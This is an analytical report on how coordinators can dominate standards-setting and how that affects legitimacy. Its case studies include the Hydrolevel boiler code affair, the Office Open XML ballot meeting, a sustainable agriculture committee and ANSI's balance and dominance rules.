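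Ali and colleagues prove that an agenda setter always gets its favourite outcome, given enough rounds, if every other outcome has an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds when a decision covers three or more separate issues, and usually fails when it covers one or two, so a setter can gain by bundling issues. Deadlines also help the setter, whose power was severely limited in earlier models with no last round. Most standards cover many issues and have deadlines, so a committee has good reason to care whether anyone besides the coordinator can put a text to the vote.

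### Hydrolevel and the unofficial answer

A case from the 1970s, described in the US Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), shows how much a few people can influence the interpretation of a standard. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit society with over 90,000 members, published a safety code for boilers that 46 states had adopted. One paragraph of the code required a device that automatically cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of a gauge.

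McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a newer competitor, sold a version with a short time delay, which stopped bubbling water from triggering it too early. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over a large customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

John James, a vice president of M&M, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at an insurance company. The conglomerate ITT held a controlling interest in Hardin's company and bought M&M within the year. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to draw a negative answer. Another M&M vice president sent it to ASME. The committee's secretary, a full-time ASME employee, followed the usual routine and passed it to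 Hardin, who wrote the reply. Hardin treated the reply as "unofficial", so he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. The secretary signed it without checking it, and it went out on ASME's letterhead on 29 April 1971.

The reply warned that a time delay gave no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This did not follow from the code, because if the device sits high enough above the minimum water level, the delay can end before the water falls that far. M&M's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

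Hydrolevel heard about the reply months later from a former customer and demanded a correction in March 1972. By the time the subcommittee took up the complaint in May, James was its chairman. In June the full committee told Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it "confirmed the intent" of the earlier answer and added a warning that James had suggested. Hydrolevel continued to lose sales. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the dispute in July 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that its officials had acted properly. James's part in the original letter became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975.

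Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value. M&M settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. A jury found ASME liable, and the trial court awarded more than $7 million, but an appeals court sent the award back for recalculation. On 17 May 1982 the Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability by six votes to three. Five of the six justices in the majority reasoned that ASME had given its officials the apparent authority to speak for it and was best placed to prevent abuse.

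ASME argued that it had never approved the scheme, that the officials had not acted for its benefit, and that Hardin had sent copies of his reply to the leaders of the full committee. In dissent, Justice Powell noted that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone and could not fully protect itself against one dishonest answer. His point about the burden on a coordinator is fair, but ASME did find a partial safeguard. After the affair it began to publish all written technical inquiries with its interpretations, and it corrected a few of them when the review found errors.

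The abuse came from people tied to one competitor and its new owner. ASME's staff had no evident stake in the outcome, but they failed by issuing an answer in the society's name that nobody else had checked. Replacing the secretary would have helped little while a chairman could still answer inquiries alone and undisclosed interests went unnoticed.

### Office Open XML and the five-day meeting

Office Open XML is a file format for Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents. Microsoft took it to Ecma International, an industry association, where a committee with members from Apple, Intel, the British Library and others worked on it. In December 2006 Ecma submitted the resulting standard to ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology, using a fast-track procedure that sends an outside standard directly to national bodies for a vote as a finished draft. ISO and IEC already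 had a standard for office documents, the OpenDocument format.

Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008), a legal news site's transcript of the official papers, gives the timetable. In January 2007 national bodies had 30 days to point out contradictions with existing standards, and 20 replied. Officials could have called a meeting to discuss these objections but went ahead with the ballot. By the close on 2 September, 87 national bodies had voted and the draft had failed. It had the support of 53% of participating members, short of the required two-thirds, and 74% of all national bodies, just short of the required 75%.

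The national bodies' votes on the draft came with 3,500 comments. ISO (2008) reported that removing duplicates left just over 1,000 separate issues. Ecma, which had submitted the draft, also wrote the 1,027 proposed replies. The national bodies had one meeting to consider them, in Geneva from 25 to 29 February 2008. The convenor, Alex Brown (2007), had set out the conditions in November in *Frequently Asked Questions regarding DIS-29500 Ballot Resolution Meeting*. There was room for about 120 delegates, and no press, observers or recordings were allowed. If time ran out, a dissatisfied country's only recourse was to vote against the draft.

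Time did run out. South Africa's national body calculated that 40 hours of meetings allowed less than two and a half minutes per reply. The draft itself was over 6,000 pages long. According to Updegrove's *Showdown in Geneva* (2008), a critical account by the standards lawyer, who was in Geneva that week, delegates discussed and voted on 63 items individually and also adopted 126 minor corrections. They dealt with the other 838 in a written ballot on the last day. Each delegation could vote on as many individual replies as it liked and choose a default vote for the rest. The default votes, by Updegrove's count, were:

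| Default vote | Participating members | All delegations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | 4 | 6 |
| Disapprove | 4 | 4 |
| Abstain | 15 | 18 |
| Refused to vote | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 32 |

Brown's decision to count observer countries turned a tie into a majority of six to four. The meeting accepted all but 13 of the 1,027 replies. National bodies then had 30 days to change their original votes, and the draft passed with 75% of participating members in favour and 14% of all votes negative.

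Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. South Africa compared the written ballot to giving Ecma a blank cheque, and said that its concern about weak password protection was never discussed. Brazil complained that the convenor had refused it time to present a proposal although Ecma's delegates had given half-hour speeches. India objected that it could not appeal against the content of the final text because it had not received the text. The rules called for the text to be distributed within a month of the meeting.

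The heads of ISO and IEC recommended rejecting all four appeals. They replied that the delegations had approved the voting method by 29 votes to none, with two abstentions, and had discussed every item that a national body raised as a priority. They argued that counting only participating members would have shut out other countries that had voted on the draft. They considered the missing final text irrelevant because countries were voting on the original draft plus the agreed changes, and said that any country that thought it had too much to read could have voted no. Lai (2008) reported in *ISO officials, others dispute Open XML meeting flawed* that Brown also defended the written ballot and the observers' votes.

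Microsoft argued in *More thoughts on last week's BRM* that the replies had improved the draft, so rejecting one would have meant preferring the uncorrected text. It added that many countries had reviewed only their own issues and abstained on the rest. This defence is reasonable, but the vote on the undiscussed replies was take-it-or-leave-it. Each reply had only to improve on the original text, and delegates had no chance to offer anything better. Both Updegrove and South Africa's national body said that delegates had changed nearly every reply they did discuss. Many of the others could presumably have been improved too, though perhaps a smaller share, since delegations probably chose the most contentious ones to discuss.

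Several parties share responsibility for this. Microsoft and Ecma chose the fast track for a very long document, Ecma wrote the replies, and officials set the length of the meeting. But the national bodies made the final decision, and they approved the standard by a wide margin. South Africa also complained that large companies were influencing national bodies and that several countries had joined the committee just before the first ballot. If so, part of the problem was who voted and who influenced them, which a longer meeting would not have solved.

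### Telling competence from dominance

Influence over a standard's text is weak evidence of dominance by itself, because someone has to write the draft and answer the comments, and the people who know most about a product often work for the companies that make it. The American Society of Civil Engineers' article on the Hydrolevel case, *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), describes their participation as ethical and valuable if interests are balanced and everyone discloses their own interests and acts in good faith. The Supreme Court likewise assumed that most ASME officials served without favouring their employers.

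A more direct test is to compare which comments the coordinator accepts. Suppose it accepts 70 of 100 comments that don't affect its interests or its funders', but only 20 of 100 that would hurt those interests. The comments in the second group may be worse. The committee could check by giving both groups to outside experts, without the commenters' names or the coordinator's replies. If the experts judge about 70 comments in each group to be sound, differences in quality cannot explain the gap. If they find only 20 sound comments in the second group, the coordinator was probably right to reject the rest.

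Honest errors should sometimes hurt the coordinator and sometimes help it, so errors that nearly always favour the same company suggest something other than honest error. A change of chair or editor can also help show where the influence comes from. If the committee keeps making similar decisions, the arguments were probably persuasive in themselves, but if its decisions start to favour the new office-holder's employer, the influence probably comes from the office. One change proves little, though, because membership and technology may change at the same time.

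How people react to scrutiny also matters. A competent drafter can usually disclose its interests, show its earlier versions and let someone else check its answers without much risk. Competence doesn't plausibly explain all of what happened in the Hydrolevel case. James and Hardin hid their part in the question, Hardin kept the answer from the subcommittee, and the mistake helped M&M. An M&M executive wrote in 1973 that James's skill at getting code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products" was a major reason for the company's success.

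The evidence on Office Open XML is less clear. The review was rushed, but the officials announced the main conditions three months in advance and the delegations agreed to the written ballot. To find out whether the rush favoured Microsoft, independent experts would have to sample the 838 replies and judge how many a proper discussion would have changed. They would also have to judge whether the remaining faults made the format harder for Microsoft's competitors to use.

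## Effects on legitimacy and participation

Most standards are voluntary, so even a well-drafted one can fail if its intended users distrust how it was made. A standards body therefore needs legitimacy, meaning that the people its rules affect accept its right to set them.

### Three kinds of legitimacy

Input legitimacy depends on who takes part and whether the different interests are balanced. Procedural legitimacy depends on how the group makes decisions, and output legitimacy on the result. *Legitimacy and Standard Development in Multi-stakeholder Initiatives*, by Hatanaka and Konefal, takes this framework from Kristina Tamm Hallström and Magnus Boström, and judges output by whether the relevant parties support and adopt the standard. Other researchers judge it by whether the standard solves the problem. A lax standard that every company adopts would do well on the first test but badly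 on the second.

When one organisation runs a standards-setting process, its choices affect who takes part, how fair the procedure seems, and whether a standard is produced and used. The organisation may seek out small groups that would never have heard of the project, or fill the committee with people who already agree with it. How it handles objections can make the procedure seem fair or rigged. A determined coordinator may be the only reason a standard ever appears, but users may ignore the standard if they see it as one organisation's project.

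Increasing one kind of legitimacy can reduce another. Kruuse (2018) describes this trade-off in *Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives and Legitimacy*, a blog post he wrote as a master's student. If a few parties do most of the work, outsiders will question who took part, but if nobody is willing to do it, the problem remains unsolved.

Schleifer (2015), in *Creating Legitimacy for Private Rules*, adds that wide participation slows decisions and leaves each party with less control, so founders have a reason to look for sources of legitimacy with fewer of these drawbacks. He cites earlier research on the Marine Stewardship Council, which sets standards for fisheries. Its founders wanted to reach the market faster than the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) had, so they rejected what the researchers call the FSC's "psychotic democracy" and relied more on scientific expertise.

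Schleifer's case studies include a roundtable on biofuels that let anyone join its working groups for free, and about 280 organisations and individuals joined. Fuel producers later complained that civil society had too much influence and that companies would not pay for this standard while cheaper ones were available. The open process had improved input legitimacy but put adoption at risk. A similar roundtable on soy limited its drafting group to nine experts from each of three chambers, which gave industry a stronger position.

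*The participation of civil society in ETSI* (Volpato and Eliantonio, 2024) starts from the view that the kinds of legitimacy reinforce each other rather than trading off, because an inclusive process should produce standards that meet more people's needs. Both views may be right in different circumstances. Adding the first customer to a committee of producers will probably improve the standard and its uptake, but adding another faction with incompatible aims may prevent agreement.

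### The Leonardo Academy and sustainable agriculture

Scientific Certification Systems (SCS), a certification company, drafted a standard for sustainable agriculture in the United States. It asked the Leonardo Academy, an ANSI-accredited non-profit, to coordinate the work of turning the draft into a national standard. The Academy took charge in September 2007. ANSI allowed projects to start with or without a draft, and the Academy started with SCS's draft. It then called publicly for committee members and chose 58 from nearly 200 applicants. SCS got one of the seats. Every member had one vote, and observers could attend and comment.

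In early 2008, before the committee had met, the Biotechnology Industry Association complained that the draft went beyond organic farming and excluded certain technologies from the outset, and that the Academy had not properly notified everyone with a stake. The Academy's president, Michael Arny, replied that the draft was only a "placeholder document" and that every part of it could change. In May and June the US Deputy Secretary of Agriculture wrote to the Academy with similar concerns, arguing that biotechnology and synthetic fertilisers fell within the legal definition of sustainable agriculture. In September officials from the Departments of Agriculture and Commerce wrote to ANSI, calling for it to withdraw the Academy's accreditation. ANSI heard both sides in December and rejected the claim in January 2009, but warned the Academy to make sure that its committee represented all stakeholders.

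The committee first met on 25 and 26 September 2008. It voted, with two objections, to set the SCS draft aside and keep it only as a reference. Members still disagreed about whether the country needed such a standard and whether it should aim for the mass market or a niche. In May 2009 they agreed to start with crops, to stop at the farm gate and to base the standard on performance. They gave the hardest questions to subcommittees that anyone interested could join. These questions included whether to accept genetically modified crops and whose science to trust. The full committee also began to meet four times a year instead of once, with three of the meetings by teleconference.

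Two camps formed. Members from conventional agriculture, including the Farm Bureau and the corn and soybean associations, wanted a standard open to all technologies. Environmental groups, certifiers and academics wanted more ambitious goals, and many opposed genetically modified crops. This second camp called itself the Earthworms, ran its own mailing list and coordinated votes by laptop during meetings. The conventional side organised too. At a meeting in Arkansas in June 2010, the committee narrowly approved economic, social and environmental principles that mostly suited the Earthworms.

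On 18 October 2010 ten conventional members resigned, and 46 national farm organisations co-signed their letter. They said that environmental groups, certification consultants and advocates of organic farming dominated the committee, and that mainstream agriculture had little say. Arny told them they were welcome to return, and the Academy advertised for new members ten days later. Three more members left in February 2011, adding that other projects would probably produce useful standards much faster.

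Work in the subcommittees largely stopped. By April 2011 the Academy had added seven members, and at that month's meeting the threshold for passing a motion rose from 50% to 60% of the members present. The committee still had only 48 members in early 2012. It had planned to finish the standard by October of that year, but was still revising a draft for public comment when Hatanaka and Konefal completed their study.

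The two sides explain the split differently. A former member said the Earthworms had seemed to support a consensus and then changed position at the last moment. Another complained that the Academy spoke of consensus while a bare majority could pass a motion. Several of those who stayed saw the resignations as a political move to discredit the project, and said the conventional members had not communicated with the committee for four months after losing the votes. Some Earthworms admitted they would probably have resigned if they had lost. The side that stayed is better represented in the evidence, since only three of the 17 interviews were with former members.

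The Academy's main power over the committee was choosing its members, and they could not agree on whether it had chosen fairly. At the first meeting, one member said that livestock farming was not represented, and an environmentalist complained that his side had fewer than a quarter of the seats and that producers probably had more than half. The Academy does not seem to have dominated the committee through its drafting or administration, since the committee dropped the draft, every member had a vote, and the Academy published nearly all the minutes.

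One interviewee described the problem with the example of 27 members outvoting 25. Under the later 60% rule, the 27 would have lost because they are only 52% of the total. But if 13 of the 25 then resigned and nobody replaced them, the same 27 would have 69% of the remaining votes, so a higher threshold protects a minority only while enough of its members stay.

Hatanaka and Konefal suggest that the committee became more cooperative after the resignations, so procedural legitimacy may have risen while input legitimacy fell. Output legitimacy was also in doubt, because the committee had lost the organisations best placed to persuade most American farmers to adopt the standard. Representatives of conventional farming expected the standard to be a niche product or irrelevant.

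Keeping them would probably have meant a weaker standard, but that could still be better for the environment if it covered more farmland. If all farms use similar amounts of pesticide per acre, a strict standard that halves use on 4% of farmland reduces the total by 2%, while a weak one that cuts use by a tenth on 30% of farmland reduces it by 3%. The strict standard would do better if it reached 8% of farmland, but nobody can know in advance how much it will cover.

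### Who comments, and which comments succeed

Most people with a stake in a standard never sit on its committee, but they can often send comments on a draft. Van der Ven (2022), in *Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards*, examined 7,945 comments from eight consultations by six organisations, on products from farmed trout to jewellery. Two research assistants sorted the comments by type of commenter and aim, then checked whether the next version of the standard contained a matching change. Their agreement was high in a sample of 794 comments that both coded (0.81, where 1 is perfect).

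Of all comments, 40% were anonymous and 11% came from campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Companies and industry associations sent 66% of the comments from identifiable sources. Only 7.8% of comments led to a visible change, but this understates the organisations' responsiveness, because 3,201 comments agreed with the text. Without those, the figure is about 13%. Success rates for the remaining comments varied widely depending on what they asked for.

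| Aim of the comment | Number | Led to a change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaken the standard | 845 | 28.4% |
| Clarify it | 1,799 | 14.2% |
| Strengthen it | 519 | 8.1% |
| Adapt it to local conditions | 328 | 4.6% |
| Ask a question | 456 | 2.9% |
| Other | 797 | 6.1% |

More people asked for weaker rules than for stricter ones, and they succeeded more often. As a result, 240 comments asking for weaker rules led to changes, compared with 42 asking for stricter ones.

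The type of commenter seemed to matter less. In van der Ven's statistical model, NGOs did neither clearly better nor clearly worse than others. Small and medium-sized firms had roughly twice the odds of success, but about half of their successful comments asked for a weaker standard and only 2% for a stricter one. Industry as a whole had about 60% lower odds. This is weak evidence that the organisations resisted industry, because more than half of companies' comments agreed with the draft and the model does not separate these from requests for change.

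The results may also reflect a coordinator favouring its own interests without pressure from a particular company. Many sustainability schemes earn fees when companies use their labels, so a scheme may gain from accepting comments that make the standard easier to meet, whoever sends them. The successful comments may instead have pointed out impractical rules or needless paperwork. The study did not assess the quality of the comments, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

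A single Sustainable Agriculture Network consultation supplied 86% of the comments, but the main pattern does not depend on it. Comments that would weaken a standard had the highest success rate at five of the six organisations. The data also exclude private conversations and everyone who never commented.

Van der Ven's later study of the same comments, *A Comparison of Stakeholder Engagement Practices in Voluntary Sustainability Standards*, found that schemes founded by industry attracted more industry comments than schemes founded jointly with NGOs, but that industry comments were no more influential in the industry-founded schemes. In both types of scheme, groups that had helped to design the original system sent a disproportionate number of comments, so a consultation open to everyone may still draw mainly on those groups.

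### A seat and a vote at ETSI

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) writes standards for telecommunications and information technology, some of them in support of European Union law. Four organisations representing consumers, the environment, trade unions and small businesses are full members of ETSI. They can attend technical meetings, read the documents and vote on many drafts. At the other two European standards bodies, they can attend and give opinions but not vote.

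Volpato and Eliantonio divide procedural legitimacy, which they call throughput legitimacy, into formal access and the ability to influence decisions. They conclude that ETSI did well on access and poorly on influence. Their evidence comes from ETSI's rules and ten interviews, eight of them with representatives of the four organisations.

ETSI's technical groups normally decide by consensus. If they cannot agree, the chair may call a vote, and a proposal needs 71% to pass. Each company's vote is weighted by its turnover. In 2022 each of the four organisations had a weight of 1, while some corporate groups had a combined weight of more than 100 across their entities.

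Votes are rare, but the voting weights also affect discussions. As at ISO and IEC, the chair judges whether an objection prevents consensus. A representative of small businesses explained that an objector can at best force a vote and then lose it. Everyone in the room knows this, so the chair has little reason to treat the objection as an obstacle.

ETSI planned to reduce the maximum voting weight of a single entity from 45 to 29 in 2024 and to raise the minimum from 1 to 3. In a hypothetical group of five companies with the maximum weight and four organisations with the minimum, the four organisations' combined share of the vote would rise from 1.7% to 7.6%, but they would still need more than 29% of the vote to block a proposal.

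The four organisations have no vote when national standards bodies approve a European standard. Until 2023 they could comment at that stage only through a national body, and their views might be weakened in that body's own position. They can now comment directly, and can appeal a technical group's decision to ETSI's board or general assembly. Volpato and Eliantonio consider these real improvements, but wrote too soon after the reform to measure its effects.

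Earlier measures concentrated on information and support. From 2020, ETSI's secretariat sent the four organisations nearly finished drafts, and a volunteer advocate spoke up for them. Interviewees found this useful but not very important, and one described the support programme as a "lightning rod" for criticism. The more active organisations could already get the documents they needed. They lacked votes, money and technical experts, so circulating drafts could do little for them, however well the secretariat did it.

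### Silence, objection, exit and rival standards

A participant that keeps losing may stop raising objections. This saves time and avoids conflict, but the committee may take its silence for agreement. Meetings can seem more harmonious as the people who disagree give up.

Objecting takes more effort and works best with outside support. The Biotechnology Industry Association and its government allies failed to end the Leonardo Academy's accreditation, but the committee dropped the draft they disliked. A formal veto can also help. The Transnational Institute's *Multistakeholderism*, a report on a 2019 workshop of 30 mostly critical participants, describes vetoes as giving civil society groups some protection but slowing decisions.

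A party that leaves gives up any direct influence over the text. Its threat to leave is powerful only if the others need it or if it can reach its goals alone. Schleifer calls these forms of bargaining power inclusion power and go-it-alone power. Conventional farmers had a good deal of both in the Leonardo case, because the standard needed them for wide adoption and they could keep farming without it. A small charity usually has neither, although its departure may damage the project's reputation.

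This makes multi-stakeholder bodies fragile, as Tamm Hallström and Boström argue in the 2010 book that Sethi (2012) reviewed in *Transnational Multi‐Stakeholder Standardization*. Such a body gets its authority from including rival interests, but each of them can weaken that authority by walking out. Because the Leonardo Academy had worked carefully to include both camps, the resignations were more damaging than they would have been in a body that had never claimed to represent everyone.

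In the case of the Partnership on AI, the party that left was a civil society group, the international digital rights organisation Access Now. Large technology companies founded the Partnership in 2016 as a forum for developing good practice in AI, and Access Now joined about three years later. In its announcement, *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, Access Now said it hoped to help establish evidence-based policies, but warned that ethical principles could be only a first step towards binding safeguards.

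Access Now resigned from the Partnership in a letter published on 13 October 2020. It wrote that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and that membership had not changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and it said members' views were too far apart for the Partnership's publications to be useful to it. With more governments open to such bans, it preferred to spend its time elsewhere.

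Of Access Now's reasons for resigning from the Partnership on AI, irreconcilable views among members is the easiest to confirm. According to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020), the members included Amazon and Microsoft, which sold facial recognition, and civil liberties groups that campaigned against it, and the Partnership took no position on its use. The claim that civil society's role was shrinking is harder to assess. Access Now gave no figures, and although more than half of the Partnership's 100 or so members were non-profit or civic groups, they did not necessarily have most of the influence.

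The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, disputed the claim that companies had not changed. She said they had begun making incremental changes and that more would take time, but she declined to name the companies involved in some of the work. The Partnership also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so outsiders could not easily tell who was right. Access Now did not accuse the staff of suppressing objections or the founders of dictating results. Its case is better evidence of the limits of consensus between opponents than of dominance by a coordinator.

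A dissatisfied party can also set up a rival standard, but it must then pay for the drafting, meetings and staff that made the first process expensive, so this option mostly helps parties that are already strong. The farm organisations that left the Leonardo committee could turn to several other projects, and the biofuel producers could point to cheaper schemes. One exception is the Forest Stewardship Council, whose founders had a background in grassroots environmentalism (Dingwerth, 2017, *Field Recognition and the State Prerogative*). They created their own standard after governments failed to agree on how to halt deforestation.

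### The case for a strong coordinator

The most obvious advantage of a strong coordinator is speed. The Leonardo Academy left almost every substantive decision to its committee and had no finished standard after nearly five years. A coordinator that defended the original draft and set firm deadlines might have published one much earlier. However, the delay came largely from a conflict over what sustainable agriculture meant, and a faster process would probably have driven the conventional farmers out sooner. Speed is more useful where participants already agree on the goal and mainly need someone to do the work.

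Strong coordination should also make a standard more coherent, because one editor can keep definitions consistent and notice when two clauses conflict. But central control does not guarantee clarity. Almost a quarter of the comments in van der Ven's sample asked for clarification, and those drafts came from organisations that each controlled their own text.

There is better evidence that a dominant coordinator provides continuity. After 13 members left its committee, the Leonardo Academy replaced them and got the subcommittees working again. A committee without permanent staff might have dissolved. But founders and their early partners can also become permanent. The Transnational Institute reports that founding organisations often remained in charge of multi-stakeholder bodies while other supporters left, and that this limited reform.

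A coordinator with narrow participation may be able to rely on good results for its legitimacy, but this depends on the field. Dingwerth argues that the private standard-setters of the 1990s had to emphasise their democratic credentials because they were new and were making rules that governments had not made. Later ones met less suspicion and, where international rules already existed, could justify themselves by their contribution to publicly agreed goals. If he is right, narrow participation is riskiest for a new organisation in a field with few public rules, which is also where a single founder is most likely to be doing the work.

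A strong coordinator can help people who could not otherwise attend. It can waive fees, hold meetings by telephone, explain jargon and pay for experts. The biofuels roundtable's free working groups and the Leonardo Academy's open subcommittees made participation cheaper, and ETSI's four civil society members valued the support they received. Such help is useful even when it is not enough, because a group that never attends has little chance of being heard.

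How much influence participation gives depends on who makes the decisions. The Transnational Institute cites a study of 45 initiatives in which 49% involved affected communities outside decision-making, such as through interviews or workshops, but only 14% had them on a governing body. It also describes an intensive two-year effort to include such communities in the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which sets standards for disclosing oil, gas and mining revenues. The effort brought the communities and their concerns into the discussions, but they had only a third of the vote, and some participants wondered whether it had been worthwhile.

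## Rules on dominance, balance and votes

Many standards bodies limit who may sit on a committee and how its votes count. ANSI, whose limits are among the most detailed, accredits more than 240 organisations to write standards and approves their work as American National Standards if they followed its procedural rules. ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that the January 2025 edition of these rules, the Essential Requirements, was still in force unchanged.

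### Balance by arithmetic, dominance by complaint

The organisation developing a standard sorts its committee's voting members into interest categories. No category may hold more than a third of the seats on a safety standard, or a majority on any other standard. ANSI (2025) describes these limits as the historical criteria, and ANSI can approve a different formula. A committee that exceeds the limits does not fail automatically, but the developer must reach out to the groups missing from the committee.

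The two limits have different effects on a vote. Under ANSI's example of a suitable approval rule, more than half the committee must return a ballot and at least two-thirds of those voting yes or no must approve. If all 12 members of a committee vote, a draft needs eight in favour. A category with four seats, the most that the safety limit allows, can't pass a draft alone or block one that the other eight members support. On an ordinary standard, a category can have six seats, which is still too few to pass a draft alone but enough to block any draft its members oppose.

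When turnout is low, members from one category can still approve a standard on a balanced committee. Suppose only seven of the 12 members return ballots, and three of the seven abstain. Three votes in favour and one against are then enough, because three is 75% of four. All three votes in favour could come from one category, even though three members are only a quarter of the committee.

When choosing categories, the developer must consider at least producers, users and a general-interest group. It may add others, but not to evade the limits. A member's category normally depends on the business interests of their employer or sponsor. If the developer or anyone else pays a member, the parties must disclose this, because the payment may change the member's category.

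ANSI sets no percentage threshold for dominance. Its definition covers leverage and strength as well as numbers, so a person with one vote can in principle dominate a committee. But a standards developer need not test for dominance unless someone with a direct and material interest claims in writing that a category, organisation or individual dominated the process. This avoids investigations of standards that nobody disputes. It also leaves participants to detect dominance, and they may not know the rule or may hesitate to accuse an organisation they rely on.

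### Twelve members and one drafter

Suppose a committee writing a safety standard has three producers, three users, three regulators and three independent experts. Each category has 25% of the seats, so the committee passes the balance test. One of the experts writes every draft and proposes the reply to every comment, but has only one vote in 12.

| ANSI rule | Does it catch the drafter? |
| --- | --- |
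| No category above one-third | No, because the limit applies to seats |
| Two-thirds approval | No, although the other members can vote the draft down |
| A written answer, with reasons, to every objection | Only if an objector gets no answer or no reasons |
| A report of unresolved objections to all voting members | Only if the report is missing or incomplete |
| Disclosure of funding | Only if someone pays the drafter, which may change the drafter's category |
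| Ban on dominance | Yes, if someone complains in writing and the drafter kept other views from fair consideration |

An organisation can write all the drafts without breaking any of these rules. If it receives 30 objections and rejects them all, with a sentence of explanation for each, it may still comply with the rule on written answers. Only the ban on dominance covers whether the drafter considered the objections fairly, and that ban is applied only if someone complains.

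The rules work better against a hidden funder. Suppose a producer pays for one member in each of the other three categories to take part. On paper, producers have three seats. If the developer reclassifies the sponsored members, producers have six of the 12 seats, which exceeds the limit of four. The committee then fails the balance test without anyone having to prove unfair treatment, provided that the members disclose who pays them.

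### How a complaint proceeds

A complaint about procedure goes first to the developer, which must have its own appeals process and complete it before submitting the standard for approval. If ANSI's Board of Standards Review then approves the standard, people who have completed an appeal to the developer have 15 working days to challenge the approval. ANSI's *Rights to appeal in the American National Standards Process* gives the fee as $1,200, which ANSI can reduce or waive in cases of hardship.

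A panel hears both sides, usually in person. Each side has 30 minutes and up to three speakers, who may not introduce facts outside the written record. The panel can then ask questions without a time limit, and it gives its decision later in writing. The losing side can appeal to a final appeals board, but must first persuade that board that the decision looks clearly wrong. The panels don't judge a standard's technical content, although they can consider whether a technical objection got a fair hearing.

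ANSI's rules do not list what proves dominance. Going by the definition, a complainant has to show both superior influence and a lack of fair consideration for other views. The record of who wrote the drafts is relevant to influence, and the record of how the committee handled objections is relevant to whether other views were considered fairly.

A recent case clarifies what the developer must supply. After a hearing on 6 August 2026, ANSI (2026) reversed its approval of a standard for training forensic document examiners, who give evidence on matters such as disputed signatures. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences had sponsored the standard. Andrew Sulner, an examiner and lawyer, and six others had complained in January 2024 that one camp in the profession dominated the committee.

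Earlier standards called for the equivalent of at least 24 months' full-time training, completed within four years. Sulner (2026), in *Appeal of March 17, 2026 Decision of the Academy Standards Board (ASB)*, argued that the new standard ended the option of training part-time over four years. Examiners who had trained full-time, mostly in government laboratories, would gain from this because they often compete with privately trained examiners for civil cases. Sulner also objected that the academy had spread these examiners across several interest categories, which kept each category under the limit and hid their majority.

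In its reply, the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (2026) said that the new standard was more flexible than the old ones because it set no maximum length for a training programme. The committee had 25 voting members in six possible categories, and the largest category had seven members, or 28%. This was within the one-third limit that the academy applies to all its committees, although ANSI requires only that no category hold a majority when a standard does not concern safety. The academy added that Sulner had no evidence that people with similar training share an economic interest or vote together.

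The academy also said that it had never asked applicants how they trained, so it couldn't have selected them on that basis. This makes deliberate stacking less likely, but it also left the academy with no way to notice an accidental imbalance. Its choice of members mattered a good deal, because a limit on each category's size still lets the developer choose the people in it. In the 2018, 2020 and 2021 rounds, the academy received 54 applications for nine places and filled eight of them, mostly from categories that were short of members.

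ANSI upheld the appeal because the academy could produce no investigation, minutes or letters showing that it had considered the written claim of dominance. It did not decide whether either camp had dominated. The panel stressed that balance and dominance are separate matters, and that someone can dominate a committee whose numbers are balanced. It found that the academy's public invitations to join were sufficient. It left open whether the interest categories suited this standard, noting that ANSI's general approval of a developer's categories does not settle whether they fit a particular subject.

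If the academy resubmits the standard, it must include a documented investigation of the claim, with its analysis and findings. The panel refused Sulner's request for an order restoring the four-year option, because that would have meant dictating technical content. Anderson, the chair of the academy's standards board, said in a statement (*ASB*) that the board would review this committee and reassess how it evaluates balance and dominance in general.

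The case gives the rule some force, since a developer can now lose its approval for ignoring a written claim of dominance. But the remedy is slow, as the hearing took place just over two and a half years after the complaint. The academy may still investigate, find no dominance and submit the same text. In the committee of 12, a complaint would likewise force the developer to examine how the drafter treated objections, but the committee would still have only one drafter.

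### Why balance has no agreed meaning

The forensic dispute was partly about which differences between people a committee should balance. Sulner estimated that the full-time camp had about 125 examiners and the part-time camp at least 50, figures that the academy said it had no means of checking. A committee made up only of examiners could reasonably be called balanced if its seats matched those proportions, but the larger camp would then have 71% of the seats, enough to win every two-thirds vote. The committee could also reasonably be called balanced if the camps had equal seats, which would protect the smaller camp but give 50 people as much weight as 125.

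Baron and colleagues trace the idea of balance to the International Association for Testing Materials, which in 1898 adopted a policy of dividing its technical committees almost equally between producers and consumers. The association could not force anyone to use its standards, so it needed both groups to accept them. Standards bodies have since applied balance to many other interests, and Baron and colleagues conclude that the term has no generally accepted definition. Bodies differ on which interests to balance and how much balance they must achieve. For example, a committee with equal numbers of producers and users may still consist entirely of large firms, or of people from two countries.

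Baron and colleagues cite a survey in which 89% of stakeholders said that standards bodies should ensure balance when considering a significant policy change. Respondents can agree on this more easily when each can have a different kind of balance in mind.

International rules mostly call for open participation. The World Trade Organization's six principles from 2000 encourage standards bodies to seek input from a wide range of interests but, according to Baron and colleagues, do not require balanced representation of interest categories. The 1994 ISO and IEC code of good practice called for national standards processes to provide for balanced representation of producers, buyers, consumers and others. The 2019 version calls only for an opportunity for an appropriate balance of interests to be represented.

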